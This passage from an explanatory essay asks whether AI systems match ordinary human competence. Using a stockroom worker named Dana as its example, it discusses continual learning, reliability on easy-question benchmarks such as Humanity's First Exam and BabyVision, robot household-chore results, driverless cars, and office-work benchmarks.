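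Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Dana rarely has to invent anything, so ARC-AGI-4 may be less relevant to ordinary competence than this benchmark.

AI has caught up with the ordinary person at short games in an orderly world, and has probably passed them. A stockroom is messier, and people take much longer to learn to work in one. The median attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes, and nothing a player learned in one game was supposed to help with the next. Chollet's formal definition also has the system start each task with a blank state, though he notes that the definition could be extended to lifelong learning.

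### Why a model stays the same after release

Much of what makes Dana useful, such as knowing which shelves held the Christmas stock, took her months to learn. Researchers call this continual learning, which means getting better from experience after deployment and keeping the improvement.

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights and runs identical copies of the model for all its customers, so even fifty corrections from a user in one conversation won't change the weights.

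Developers have several reasons not to let a released model keep learning from its users. When a neural network trains on new material, it tends to lose some of what it knew before, a problem that researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. Adjusting weights also usually takes many examples, whereas a person can learn a new door code after hearing it once. If all customers shared a model that learned from each of them, one firm's secrets could turn up in another firm's answers. Developers also test a model for safety before releasing it, and the results might no longer apply if the model kept changing. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist messages.

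A model's weights can change during use. In the 2024 ARC Prize contest, the breakthrough method was test-time training, in which a system trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before answering it. This raised the best score on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to 53.5%. But each puzzle is tiny, and keeping hundreds of such changes without damaging the rest of the model is much harder.

### Notes, long contexts and retraining

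The simplest substitute for memory is a file of notes that the harness shows to the model at the start of each session. Notes work well for a door code, which the model will copy correctly every time, more reliably than most people would. They work less well for things whose importance becomes clear only later. In December nobody had reason to write down where the Christmas stock was, but Dana remembered it anyway. A model that depends on notes has to recognise what will matter, describe it clearly enough for a reader with no memory of the event, and then think to look it up, which was Henry Molaison's difficulty.

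In games that take people a few minutes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when it kept its reasoning and 70.3% on the standard harness, where it had only its notes. The difference gives a rough idea of how much is lost without the reasoning, though some of it probably arises because OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning in view, so the standard harness is unfamiliar to them. Models do seem to be getting better at working from notes alone, since the best score rose from 62.7% in September to 81.2% in November.

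A second substitute is to keep everything in the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. The longest contexts in common use hold about a million tokens, or pieces of words, which is more than the whole of *War and Peace*. A model can learn a good deal within its context, as the ARC games show. But it has to process all of that text again for each new task, which costs money, and OpenAI reports that a very full context can slightly impair performance. Months of work would not fit anyway. Compaction makes room by summarising the text, but the summary loses details that seemed unimportant at the time.

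The developer can also retrain the model, or a customer can pay for extra training on its own records. Both change the model's weights, so the knowledge lasts. Extra training suits a large firm with 50,000 past customer enquiries much better than a shop that needs the model to know that the roll in its label printer tends to jam. The developer's new versions add recent public knowledge every few months, but nothing about Dana's shelves.

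### Is this the main missing ability?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in a June 2025 essay that the lack of continual learning was the biggest obstacle to AI doing people's jobs. He had spent more than 100 hours trying to use language models for his own work, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. They did passably at first but never improved, because he couldn't give them lasting feedback. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes were.

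In 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared language models to people with anterograde amnesia, the condition Molaison had. He later told Patel that fixing the shortcomings of AI agents, including their lack of continual learning, would take about a decade. Karpathy suspected that sleep helps people turn the day's events into lasting knowledge, and pointed out that models have no equivalent. In 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also listed continual learning among the abilities that current systems lack.

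Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was less worried when he spoke to Patel in February 2026. He expected progress on continual learning within a year or two, and thought broad training and long contexts might be enough for most valuable work even without it. He gave the example of programming, where models had become very useful without learning on the job. Patel replied that programming is a special case because a software project is a written record of almost everything a newcomer needs. A model can read the whole project in a minute, while a video editor's sense of what an employer likes is not written down anywhere.

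Much of this disagreement is about how much of a job can be written down. Programming and bookkeeping leave thorough records, but stockroom work leaves very few. It may help to record everything and let the model search the record, so that it doesn't have to select what matters in advance. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's prize for best paper with a system that keeps a full history of what the model saw and did in a game and lets it search that history with code. A few minutes of coloured grids are far easier to search than six months of work in a shop, though a shop could also install cameras to record that work.

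Prior knowledge also reduces the need to learn. A model that has read thousands of printer manuals may be able to print a shop's labels without a demonstration. On Chollet's definition this is no sign of intelligence, since the model had the knowledge from the start, but it is still useful to the shop. Prior knowledge doesn't help with facts specific to one workplace, such as the door code or what the manager means by "the blue ones".

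Few studies measure learning on the job directly, and most of those cover short periods. CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University published in February 2026, gives models long documents of unfamiliar material, such as the rules of an invented game, and sets tasks that require applying it. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved about 24% of the tasks. The marking was strict. GPT-5.1 is also a year old now, so today's models would probably do much better. But CL-bench gives a model all the material at once, in writing, whereas Patel's complaint was about feedback that arrives gradually over months from someone who may never explain it properly.

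## Which simple questions do the best models still get wrong?

Dana didn't need any experience of her workplace to discover that a box of saucepans was missing. She could count, read a label and tell blue from green long before she applied for the job, as could every other applicant. Employers rarely check people for these skills, but AI models need to be tested for them separately, because a model that can help prove a famous theorem may still miscount a dozen boxes in a photograph.

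Google DeepMind published a test of simple questions, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmarks measure the hardest things a model can do and don't show how dependably it does easy ones.

### How the exam was built

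Kelly and colleagues started with model errors that people had shared on X and Reddit, and with other lists of known failures. They sorted a pilot set of 500 questions into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, naming colours or following a formatting rule. Then they wrote new questions for each skill, which they called seeds, so that none could have appeared in any model's training data.

A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. In May and June 2026 the team put each candidate to five models, four times each: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two versions of Claude (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and two of Google's Gemini 3.1 (Pro and the smaller Flash-Lite). They dropped any question that all five models answered correctly every time.

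The finished exam has 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Google has published 112 questions and keeps the other 432 private.

One published question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order (green, yellow, white, blue, blue). Another shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them (four). Neither requires any knowledge, but to answer the neon question the solver has to separate the words, count to the third letter in each and keep the colours in order.

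Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, led by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 97.8%. The headline measure is much stricter, because a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers every question correctly on all four tries. On this measure the top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%.

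Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23% (Rojas 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Miscounting would have lost Dana's shop a box of saucepans.

### Right once and right every time

Reliability means getting a task right every time, including under small changes, and it can be much lower than a single-try score suggests. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and that its slips are independent, so that a wrong answer on one try makes a wrong answer on the next no more likely. In *k* tries,

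chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance of success every time = *p*^*k*

If a model answers a question correctly 97% of the time and its tries are independent, it has over a 99.999% chance of getting at least one of four tries right, but an 88.5% chance of getting all four right. A benchmark that credits the best of four tries would show this model as nearly perfect, while one that requires all four to be right would show it failing more than one question in ten. The chance of getting every try right keeps falling as the number of tries grows. At 97% per step, a job of 23 steps would go wrong more often than not if nobody caught the mistakes.

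These formulas assume that slips are independent, but two models with the same single-try score can behave quite differently. One might slip at random on 3% of its answers, whatever the question. Another might always answer the same 97 questions out of 100 correctly and always get the other three wrong.

| | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
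| Random slips | 97% | Over 99.999% | 88.5% |
| Fixed weak spots | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Repetition reduces random slips. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would raise accuracy from 97% to 99.7%. This doesn't help with a fixed weak spot, because the model will give the wrong answer all three times. But an employer can identify a fixed weak spot and give that task to somebody else, which is impossible with errors that could turn up anywhere.

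### Slips or weak spots?

Published figures from Humanity's First Exam suggest that the best models' errors cluster in certain question families. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its chance of getting all 16 answers in a family right would be 0.978^16, or about 70%, and it would fail about 41 of the 136 families. Its actual score of 92.4% means it failed only about 10.

At the other extreme, if Astra got the same questions wrong on every try, its 2.2% error rate would mean 12 wrong answers out of 544 on each try. If each of those questions were in a different family, Astra would pass 124 of the 136 families, or 91.2%. The table gives the same calculation for the top five, using 97% as their typical single-try score.

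| | Single try | Family score if slips were random | Actual family score | Family score if the same questions failed every time, each in a different family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% | 91% |
| Top five, average | About 97% | 61% | 85.8% | 88% |

The actual scores are close to the right-hand column and far from what random slips would produce. Astra's is slightly above that column, which can only happen if some of the questions it does badly on belong to the same family. So the errors are concentrated in a few places, and a model that gets one question wrong is likely to have trouble with closely related ones too.

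This doesn't quite show that the models are unable to answer those questions. A model that reads a certain kind of picture correctly half the time will get such a picture right at least once in four tries 94% of the time, but on all four tries only 6% of the time. The family score can't distinguish this model from one that never reads the picture correctly.

Kelly and colleagues also report how often a model solved a family at least once, which they treat as the ceiling of its ability. All of the top five models scored 100%. But if one right answer anywhere in the family is enough, as Faisal's description suggests, the standard is very low, because a model could always misread one of the four pictures and still score 100%. Even the model with a family score of 18.6% met it at least 98.5% of the time.

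The most likely explanation is something between inability and carelessness. A person reading a sign at the limit of their eyesight gets it right on some days and not on others, even if they can read and are concentrating. Moving closer would help them. A sharper image or a tool for enlarging part of it might help a model in the same way, but Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools.

### What the choice of questions does to the result

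The exam included only seeds that at least one model had already got wrong, so it can't show how often models fail at simple questions in general. The filter would have removed most of the easy questions people ask a model in a day, because all five models would have answered them correctly every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate on an ordinary mixture of easy questions would presumably be below 2.2%.

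The filter was fairly loose, though. Five models tried each candidate question four times, and a single error in those 20 tries was enough to keep it. If all five models had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, it would still get through about 64% of the time. The exam therefore probably mixes questions that models regularly fail with others that one model happened to get wrong once. This may help explain why single-try scores are so high on questions chosen for difficulty. The leading models also made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

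The choice of questions also affects the finding about vision. Image questions account for 73% of the wrong answers, but they make up 58% of the test (316 of 544 questions). Models are therefore roughly twice as likely to get an image question wrong as a text question, which is a real difference but a smaller one than the 73% suggests. Only four of the 136 question families test common sense about the physical world, which matters a great deal in a stockroom, and three test basic arithmetic.

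An exam built this way will keep showing failures as long as people can find new ones. Google is running a contest until 15 December in which the public can submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, and it plans to use them to update the exam. A low score on the next version would therefore partly reflect how hard the contestants had searched. It would also be informative to know how much searching it takes to find such questions, but nobody has reported this.

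### Seeing without words

*BabyVision* (2026) is a useful check because a question could be included without a model having failed it. Chen, Xie and colleagues based the types of task on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They collected about 4,000 images, removed those that depended on reading or cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts independently agreed on its answer. The 388 remaining questions ask the viewer, for instance, to find the odd one out among 49 drawings of a tiger or to follow tangled lines from animals to their homes.

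In January 2026 adults averaged 94.1% on these questions. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7% over three runs, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On one task, counting the blocks in a drawing of a three-dimensional stack, the adults made no errors and no model scored above 20.5%. Occasional slips can't explain a score that low, so the models of the time mostly could not do the task.

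Chen and colleagues also gave a shorter version to 80 children. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview clearly beat that age group, and it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. The article's title exaggerates how easy toddlers find the tasks, since the three-year-olds got only about 40% right. The twelve-year-olds got about 88%.

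Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck", in which a model converts a picture into something like language before reasoning about it and loses whatever words can't capture. Words can capture "a red car on a road" well, but not the exact curve of an edge or the point where two lines cross. This would explain why Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped far less with images than with text, since a model can't recover a detail by thinking longer if the detail was lost before reasoning began.

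To test this explanation, they had image generators answer 280 of the questions by drawing, for example by tracing the path through a maze. The best, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of the generators solved any of the mazes. Drawing alone was evidently not enough, but these systems were built to make pictures, not to solve problems, so the result doesn't refute the explanation.

Scores have risen quickly since then. By June 2026 Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had reached 68.5%, according to LLM Stats' *BabyVision*. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists Kimi K2.6's successor, Kimi K3, at 85.7% "with Python", meaning that the model could write and run code as it worked. Code can crop an image, enlarge it, or measure the colour of each dot, so this score is not strictly comparable with the January ones. It still counts towards ordinary competence, just as a blind person's screen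 reader does. In less than a year, the gap between adults and the best reported model shrank from 44 points to about 8.

The adults also made mistakes. They scored 100% on three of the eight kinds of task that involve fine visual detail, but only 80% when they had to find two identical items in a set. The 94.1% is a group average, and many people with ordinary eyesight and patience would score below it.

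### Trick questions in plain text

Most text questions that once separated people from models no longer do. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions that test reasoning about objects moving through space and time, social situations, and trick wording. They require no more than a high-school education. For a long time, every model scored below the human average of 83.7%.

In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took the lead on SimpleBench with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%, according to Mikhail Doroshenko, whose newsletter tracks benchmark records. The SimpleBench team has since struck through its website's claim that people outscored every tested model, as well as the words "Still Surpasses" in its old subtitle. At least one model must therefore have reached or passed the human baseline.

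The 83.7% baseline comes from nine people. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, which would not be unusual, the true average for people like them could easily be 8 points higher or lower. Claude Fable 5 might already have been better than the average person in June, or the average person might still be better than the best model today. Testing 200 volunteers would reduce the uncertainty to between one and two points and would cost very little compared with developing a model.

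People also got about one in six SimpleBench questions wrong. The questions need no special knowledge, but they are trick questions that exploit habits people also have.

### Are people as consistent as that?

Humanity's First Exam sets a standard that its designers did not require people to meet. Four human raters tried each seed, and Kelly and colleagues kept it only if at least three got it right. According to Faisal, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Since every kept seed had a human score of 75% or 100%, this average implies that for more than a third of the seeds, one of the four raters answered incorrectly.

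GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try error rate is 2.2%, about a quarter of the raters' 9.2%. The raters' score covers the seed questions, while the model's covers all 544. Still, the comparison should have favoured people, because the designers dropped any seed that most raters failed and kept only those that a model had got wrong.

A person's family score is harder to estimate. If the raters made random slips at a rate of 9.2%, they would pass about 21% of the families, hardly better than the weakest model. Their errors probably clustered, because some people are bad at counting and others misread instructions, and clustered errors would fail fewer families. But nobody can get all 16 answers right more often than they get a typical single answer right. A person who does as well on the variations as the raters did on the seeds therefore can't score above 90.8%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%.

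The raters may have been in a hurry. Someone who glances at a picture of coffee mugs for a small payment and wrongly says "five" has made a careless mistake, and would probably correct it if the answer mattered. Nobody has published the experiment that would settle this, which would ask the same people the same easy questions several times, sometimes with a reward for getting every one right. It would be awkward to run because people remember their earlier answers.

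Other human data are more representative but don't fill this gap. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) draws on ReliabilityBench, a 2024 benchmark with 401 questions, each worded 27 ways, on subjects including simple sums, rearranged letters and geography. Its makers tested the questions on 189 residents of the United States and Britain, aged 19 to 78, and used their success rates to measure each question's difficulty. Choosing easy questions this way is fairer than looking for ones that models fail. But the benchmark has no images, where the models are weakest, and the data contain no information about individual participants, so they can't show how consistent any one person is.

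People do have a habit of checking. When Dana's saucepans came up one box short, she counted again before she spoke to the driver. Humanity's First Exam marks the answer a model gives, but not whether the model would have noticed that something was wrong. A shop could add a second count, which would work well for random slips. For a weak spot in the model, it would need a different kind of check, such as a barcode scanner or a model from another company.

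Every copy of a model also has the same weak spots. If a chain of two hundred shops used one model to check deliveries, and that model miscounted boxes stacked in a certain way, all two hundred shops could sign for the same short delivery on the same morning. Two hundred people might well make more mistakes than the model over a year, but they would make different ones, and anyone who counted correctly would report the shortage to head office.

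## Can robots do the physical tasks that people find easy?

When Dana checks a delivery, she cuts the film off the pallet, counts the forty boxes, lifts them and finds shelf space for each. She can do the physical work while thinking about something else, but it is very hard for a robot, especially in an unfamiliar stockroom.

### Why easy things are hard to build

In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it was comparatively easy to get a computer to play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible" to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Other researchers noticed the same thing in the 1980s, but it became known as Moravec's paradox.

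Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grabbing things for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die young. Large parts of the human brain do this work, mostly without people being aware of it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. On this view, reasoning feels harder than catching a ball because people are much worse at it, so an engineer trying to match human reasoning has a much lower standard to meet.

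Moravec also thought that robots mainly lacked computing power. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he compared the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates, and expected a thousandfold increase in computing power to bring them level with reptiles. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the retina. Since the brain is about 100,000 times as large, he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second, and predicted that cheap machines would reach this in the 2020s. They more or less have, since a graphics card costing about $2,000 now does roughly 100 trillion calculations a second. Robots still struggle in kitchens, so computing power can't be all that was missing.

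The rival explanation is that robots have too little training data. Language models learned from billions of pages that people had written, including a great deal of mathematics and code, but hardly anyone has recorded the pressure of their fingers on a glass. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) points out that each piece of robot training data requires either a physical robot doing the task or a detailed simulation, and both are slow and expensive.

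Object recognition is a useful test because it is an ancient skill for which data is plentiful. Programs overtook a practised volunteer on ImageNet in 2015, a few years after researchers had gathered over a million labelled photographs. This favours the data explanation, since programs should have struggled with recognition for much longer than with chess if a skill's evolutionary age were what made it hard. The two explanations are compatible, though. Evolution may have given people a head start that lets them learn to grip a new object in a few tries, whereas a machine has to get the same knowledge from data.

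Another objection is that the paradox reflects which tasks researchers chose to study. They spend little time on tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as telling whether a light is on, or hard for both, such as forecasting next year's share prices. Looking only at the remaining tasks, where people and machines differ, makes it seem as if human ease and machine difficulty always go together. This is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict which skill machines will acquire next. But unloading a pallet is still hard for robots, and researchers can measure how well robots do chores whether or not the paradox is a general law.

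### Chores in simulation

The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge completed 12.4% of its attempts at household tasks, all in simulation. The full report from Stanford HAI, an institute at Stanford University, shows that this is the source of the 12% success rate that many people quoted in 2026. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) says that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks" such as folding clothes or washing dishes, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) repeat the figure in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

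The challenge draws on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 household activities based on surveys of what people want robots to do. The 2025 round used 50, from turning on a radio to cooking a hot dog. The 50 tasks took 6.6 minutes on average, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). Each entry controlled a simulated robot with wheels, two arms, and cameras on its head and wrists. It tried every task ten times from varied starting arrangements.

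People had recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by operating the robot remotely, and entrants could train their software on them. A person could therefore do all 50 tasks with the same robot, so it was the software that fell short.

The challenge reports a full success rate and a "Q-score". A full success requires meeting every goal condition, while the Q-score gives partial credit. If the task is to put four cans in a bin and the robot manages three, it gets a Q-score of 0.75 but no full success. The 2025 winner had a Q-score of 0.26, about twice its full success rate.

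Robots do much better at short tasks than at long chores. On RLBench, a simulated test of actions such as picking up and stacking objects, the best system succeeded 89.4% of the time. Many BEHAVIOR tasks combine five to ten skills, according to *Openpi Comet* (2025). If a robot performed each skill correctly 89.4% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would finish 57% of chores with five skills and 33% of those with ten. Actual success rates on BEHAVIOR were much lower, probably because each skill has to start from wherever the last one left the robot and the objects.

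The 2026 challenge had 100 tasks and seven simulated homes instead of three (*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026). It also allowed less time. The 2025 winners came ninth with an entry that fully completed 27.3% of attempts (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, 2026). On the 50 tasks common to both years, their trained model's Q-score rose from 0.260 to 0.371. The best of the eight higher-ranked entries probably completed more than 27.3% of attempts.

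For 14 tasks, Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, to control the robot as a coding agent with tools for looking and moving. Astra practised on training versions of each task and began every attempt with a copy of that practice session. Its average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the model they had trained on about 1,950 hours of demonstrations. They chose these tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the result doesn't carry over to the other 86. A simulator can also pause while a model thinks, but real objects keep moving. Even so, a model best known for mathematics and code controlled the robot better than a specialised system did, which is some evidence that one ability underlies these different skills.

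### Chores in real buildings

Robots already do some jobs well without a human operator. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed the evidence in February, much of it from the robots' makers.

| Task | Success rate | Evidence from new places |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and moving goods in a warehouse | Over 99% | Little needed, since the warehouse suits the robot |
| Folding napkins | 99.4% over 24 hours | Yes |
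| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Yes, in a new home |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | About 95% | None |
| Folding jeans | 75% | Limited |
| Precise tasks such as turning a key | About 52% | None |
| Making pasta or a salad | No attempt by a general-purpose robot | None |

Robots do best where the objects are alike and the surroundings stay the same. They were typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work while its owner is out. A bigger problem is that homes keep changing, and owners won't want to retrain a robot whenever they buy something like a new duvet.

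Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, ran the largest test in unfamiliar homes in September 2026. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco that its robots had never entered and gave the robots three chores: tidying up 13 to 15 toys, folding towels and making a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the robot had up to a minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and that a folded towel's four corners had to lie within an inch of each other. Partial completion earned no credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety.

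The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). If that rate applied to each chore and failures were independent, a household would get all three chores done on about 18% of days. An ordinary adult would finish all three on nearly every day.

The homes, toys and bedding were new to the robots, but Figure had already trained the software for all three chores elsewhere, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The test therefore shows progress in working in unfamiliar bedrooms, but not whether the robot could learn a new chore, such as cleaning a bath. Figure's previous model needed training data from the place where it would work, while the new one, Helix 2.5, did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as the old one had at a single familiar site.

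Figure also tested the data explanation by training two versions of the software with the same design and the same examples of the chores. Only one had first learned from Index, the company's collection of videos of people doing physical tasks. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that contributors had uploaded more than 16 million videos and were adding half an hour of footage every second. The version without Index succeeded in 9% of trials. The version with it did far better but still failed in nearly half of its trials on three chores.

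*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, took a different approach. GPT Astra chose among ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and kept a record of where it had seen each object. With no training for the room it was in, a humanoid robot tidied a kitchen and fetched medicine that was out of sight when the user asked for it. Using memory to interpret a vague request is close to what Dana did with the blue boxes. But two filmed demonstrations can't show how often the system fails.

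Some home robots on sale rely on people. 1X takes orders for NEO, a humanoid that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. In early 2026 it could open a door by itself but probably couldn't do anything that took longer than about 30 seconds, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. In October Market Business News still described NEO's independent abilities as basic. For harder chores the owner books a session in which a 1X employee in California sees through the robot's cameras and controls it. This counts as constant help, so a chore done this way is evidence of the employee's competence.

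*Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoid robots for home cleaning. Customers of such a service could be satisfied even if people controlled the robots remotely, so their satisfaction would not show that the robots had worked alone.

### Driving

Machines have come further in driving than in any other everyday physical skill. By late 2025, Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, was giving about 450,000 driverless rides a week in five American cities.

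Waymo compares its crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. In figures through September 2025 that Stanford HAI reproduces, Waymo's cars were in 94 crashes in which someone reported an injury, compared with an expected 501 for human drivers. The gap was widest for collisions between vehicles at junctions (8, compared with an expected 198) and much narrower for rear-end collisions (44, compared with 76).

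Waymo did the calculation itself, so it deserves some caution. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a careful driver would do better. But drunk drivers alone are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, and Waymo's cars are probably safer than most ordinary drivers on the roads where they operate.

Those roads are in areas that Waymo has mapped in detail, mostly places with good weather, and remote staff can help when a car gets stuck. Waymo took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public. A teenager can learn to drive with about 50 hours of practice, then drive through an unfamiliar town in the rain and carry the shopping indoors.

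Driving is also an unusually forgiving physical task. As Rivière and Denain point out, a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. A driver mostly has to avoid touching things, while a stockroom worker has to handle them correctly. A driver controls a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake, whereas the model that Larchenko and colleagues trained for BEHAVIOR had to set 21 values at every step. Road builders have spent a century making roads predictable, with lanes, signs and traffic lights.

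Waymo's record shows that a machine can surpass ordinary people at a physical skill, given enough data, money and time. It is weak evidence of a general ability to act in the world, because the same system can't pick up a suitcase. If each physical skill took as long as driving, Dana's job would be safe for generations. The results with Index and Astra suggest that other skills won't take that long, since in both cases a system applied what it had learned elsewhere to a new physical task.

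### Does the body belong in the bar?

Most jobs have to be done in person. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. They used surveys about each occupation, and ruled out those in which workers mostly handle objects, operate vehicles or work outdoors. The other 63% include some jobs that require a person's presence more than manual work, such as a security guard's. But the jobs that people can do from home pay better on average and more often require a degree, so among jobs that require neither a degree nor a licence, the share that must be done in person is probably well above 63%.

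If ordinary human competence includes those jobs, no AI system is close to it. A hotel would soon fire a worker who failed at 44% of the beds and towels, and most places where people work with their hands are less tidy than a hotel room.

There is a reasonable case for leaving physical tasks out of the comparison. A person paralysed from the neck down can be an excellent accountant, and we would not call their mind incomplete. Legg and Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical tasks from their definitions for a similar reason. Software also has no home to look after, so much of an ordinary person's daily life, such as cooking and washing, has no equivalent for it.

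Excluding physical tasks changes the claim, however. A system that met the bar only for office work done from home would be competent at a minority of the jobs that people like Dana do. The failures with towels are irrelevant to those desk jobs, but a model would need to do the work for weeks without someone checking every step.

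## Could an AI system hold down an ordinary job?

Suppose Maya gets the bookkeeping job at the kitchenware shop and does it from home. Entering forty invoices is a task with a start and a finish. She has everything she needs in front of her, and anyone can check the result. Her job includes many tasks like this, but also work that nobody would write down as a task. The manager asks for "the usual figures" by Friday, and she has to find out that he means last month's sales without the online orders. One invoice is missing, so she searches the shared folder and her email and then rings the supplier. In March she agrees that a customer can pay in June, and she has to remember that when June comes. If she enters a sum twice, she needs to notice that the total looks odd before the tax return goes out.

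An AI system could do most of Maya's tasks well and still fail at her job. Most work benchmarks test individual tasks. Scores are usually much lower on benchmarks where the model has to find out some of what it needs to know.

### Tasks with everything supplied

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyer, nurse and property manager. The professionals, who had an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks from their own jobs and produced a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation for each. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's version with the human one without knowing which was which. *GDPval* (2025) also compares the speed and cost of models and professionals. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks.

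The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A score of 50% is roughly parity, so models now produce better documents than experienced professionals do, and presumably much better ones than a typical new bookkeeper would.

The GDPval comparison has limits. The prompt for each task includes every detail the model needs, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, whereas gathering those details is a large part of a real job. Human experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The score also ignores how narrow a win is or how bad a loss is, so an employee who made better spreadsheets than a colleague four days a week but paid the wrong supplier on the fifth would score well.

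In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the tasks take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version, and most require moving information between applications. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) puts the typical human time at about 1.6 hours per task. When a task requires the user's permission or extra information, a simulated user supplies it.

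Testers can score OSWorld 2.0 by giving credit only for perfect results or by averaging partial credit over all 108 tasks. A model could score 70% on the second measure while finishing far fewer than 70% of the tasks. Scores are still rising quickly. Anthropic reported 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a slightly later version, OSWorld 2.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

AutomationBench is closer to Maya's afternoon. It comes from Zapier, a company that connects business software, and covers sales, marketing, operations, customer support, finance and personnel. A single task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service (Shepard and Salimans, *AutomationBench*, 2026). The agent has to discover how each one works, follow a written policy and ignore misleading records. A program then checks whether the right data ended up in the right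 places. According to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the current version has 600 public tasks and gives no credit for checks that a model would pass by doing nothing.

When Zapier released the benchmark in April 2026, the best models scored below 10%. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 41.4% in September. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. The top score rose fivefold in seven months, but the best model still failed nearly half of its attempts.

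### How long a task can AI complete?

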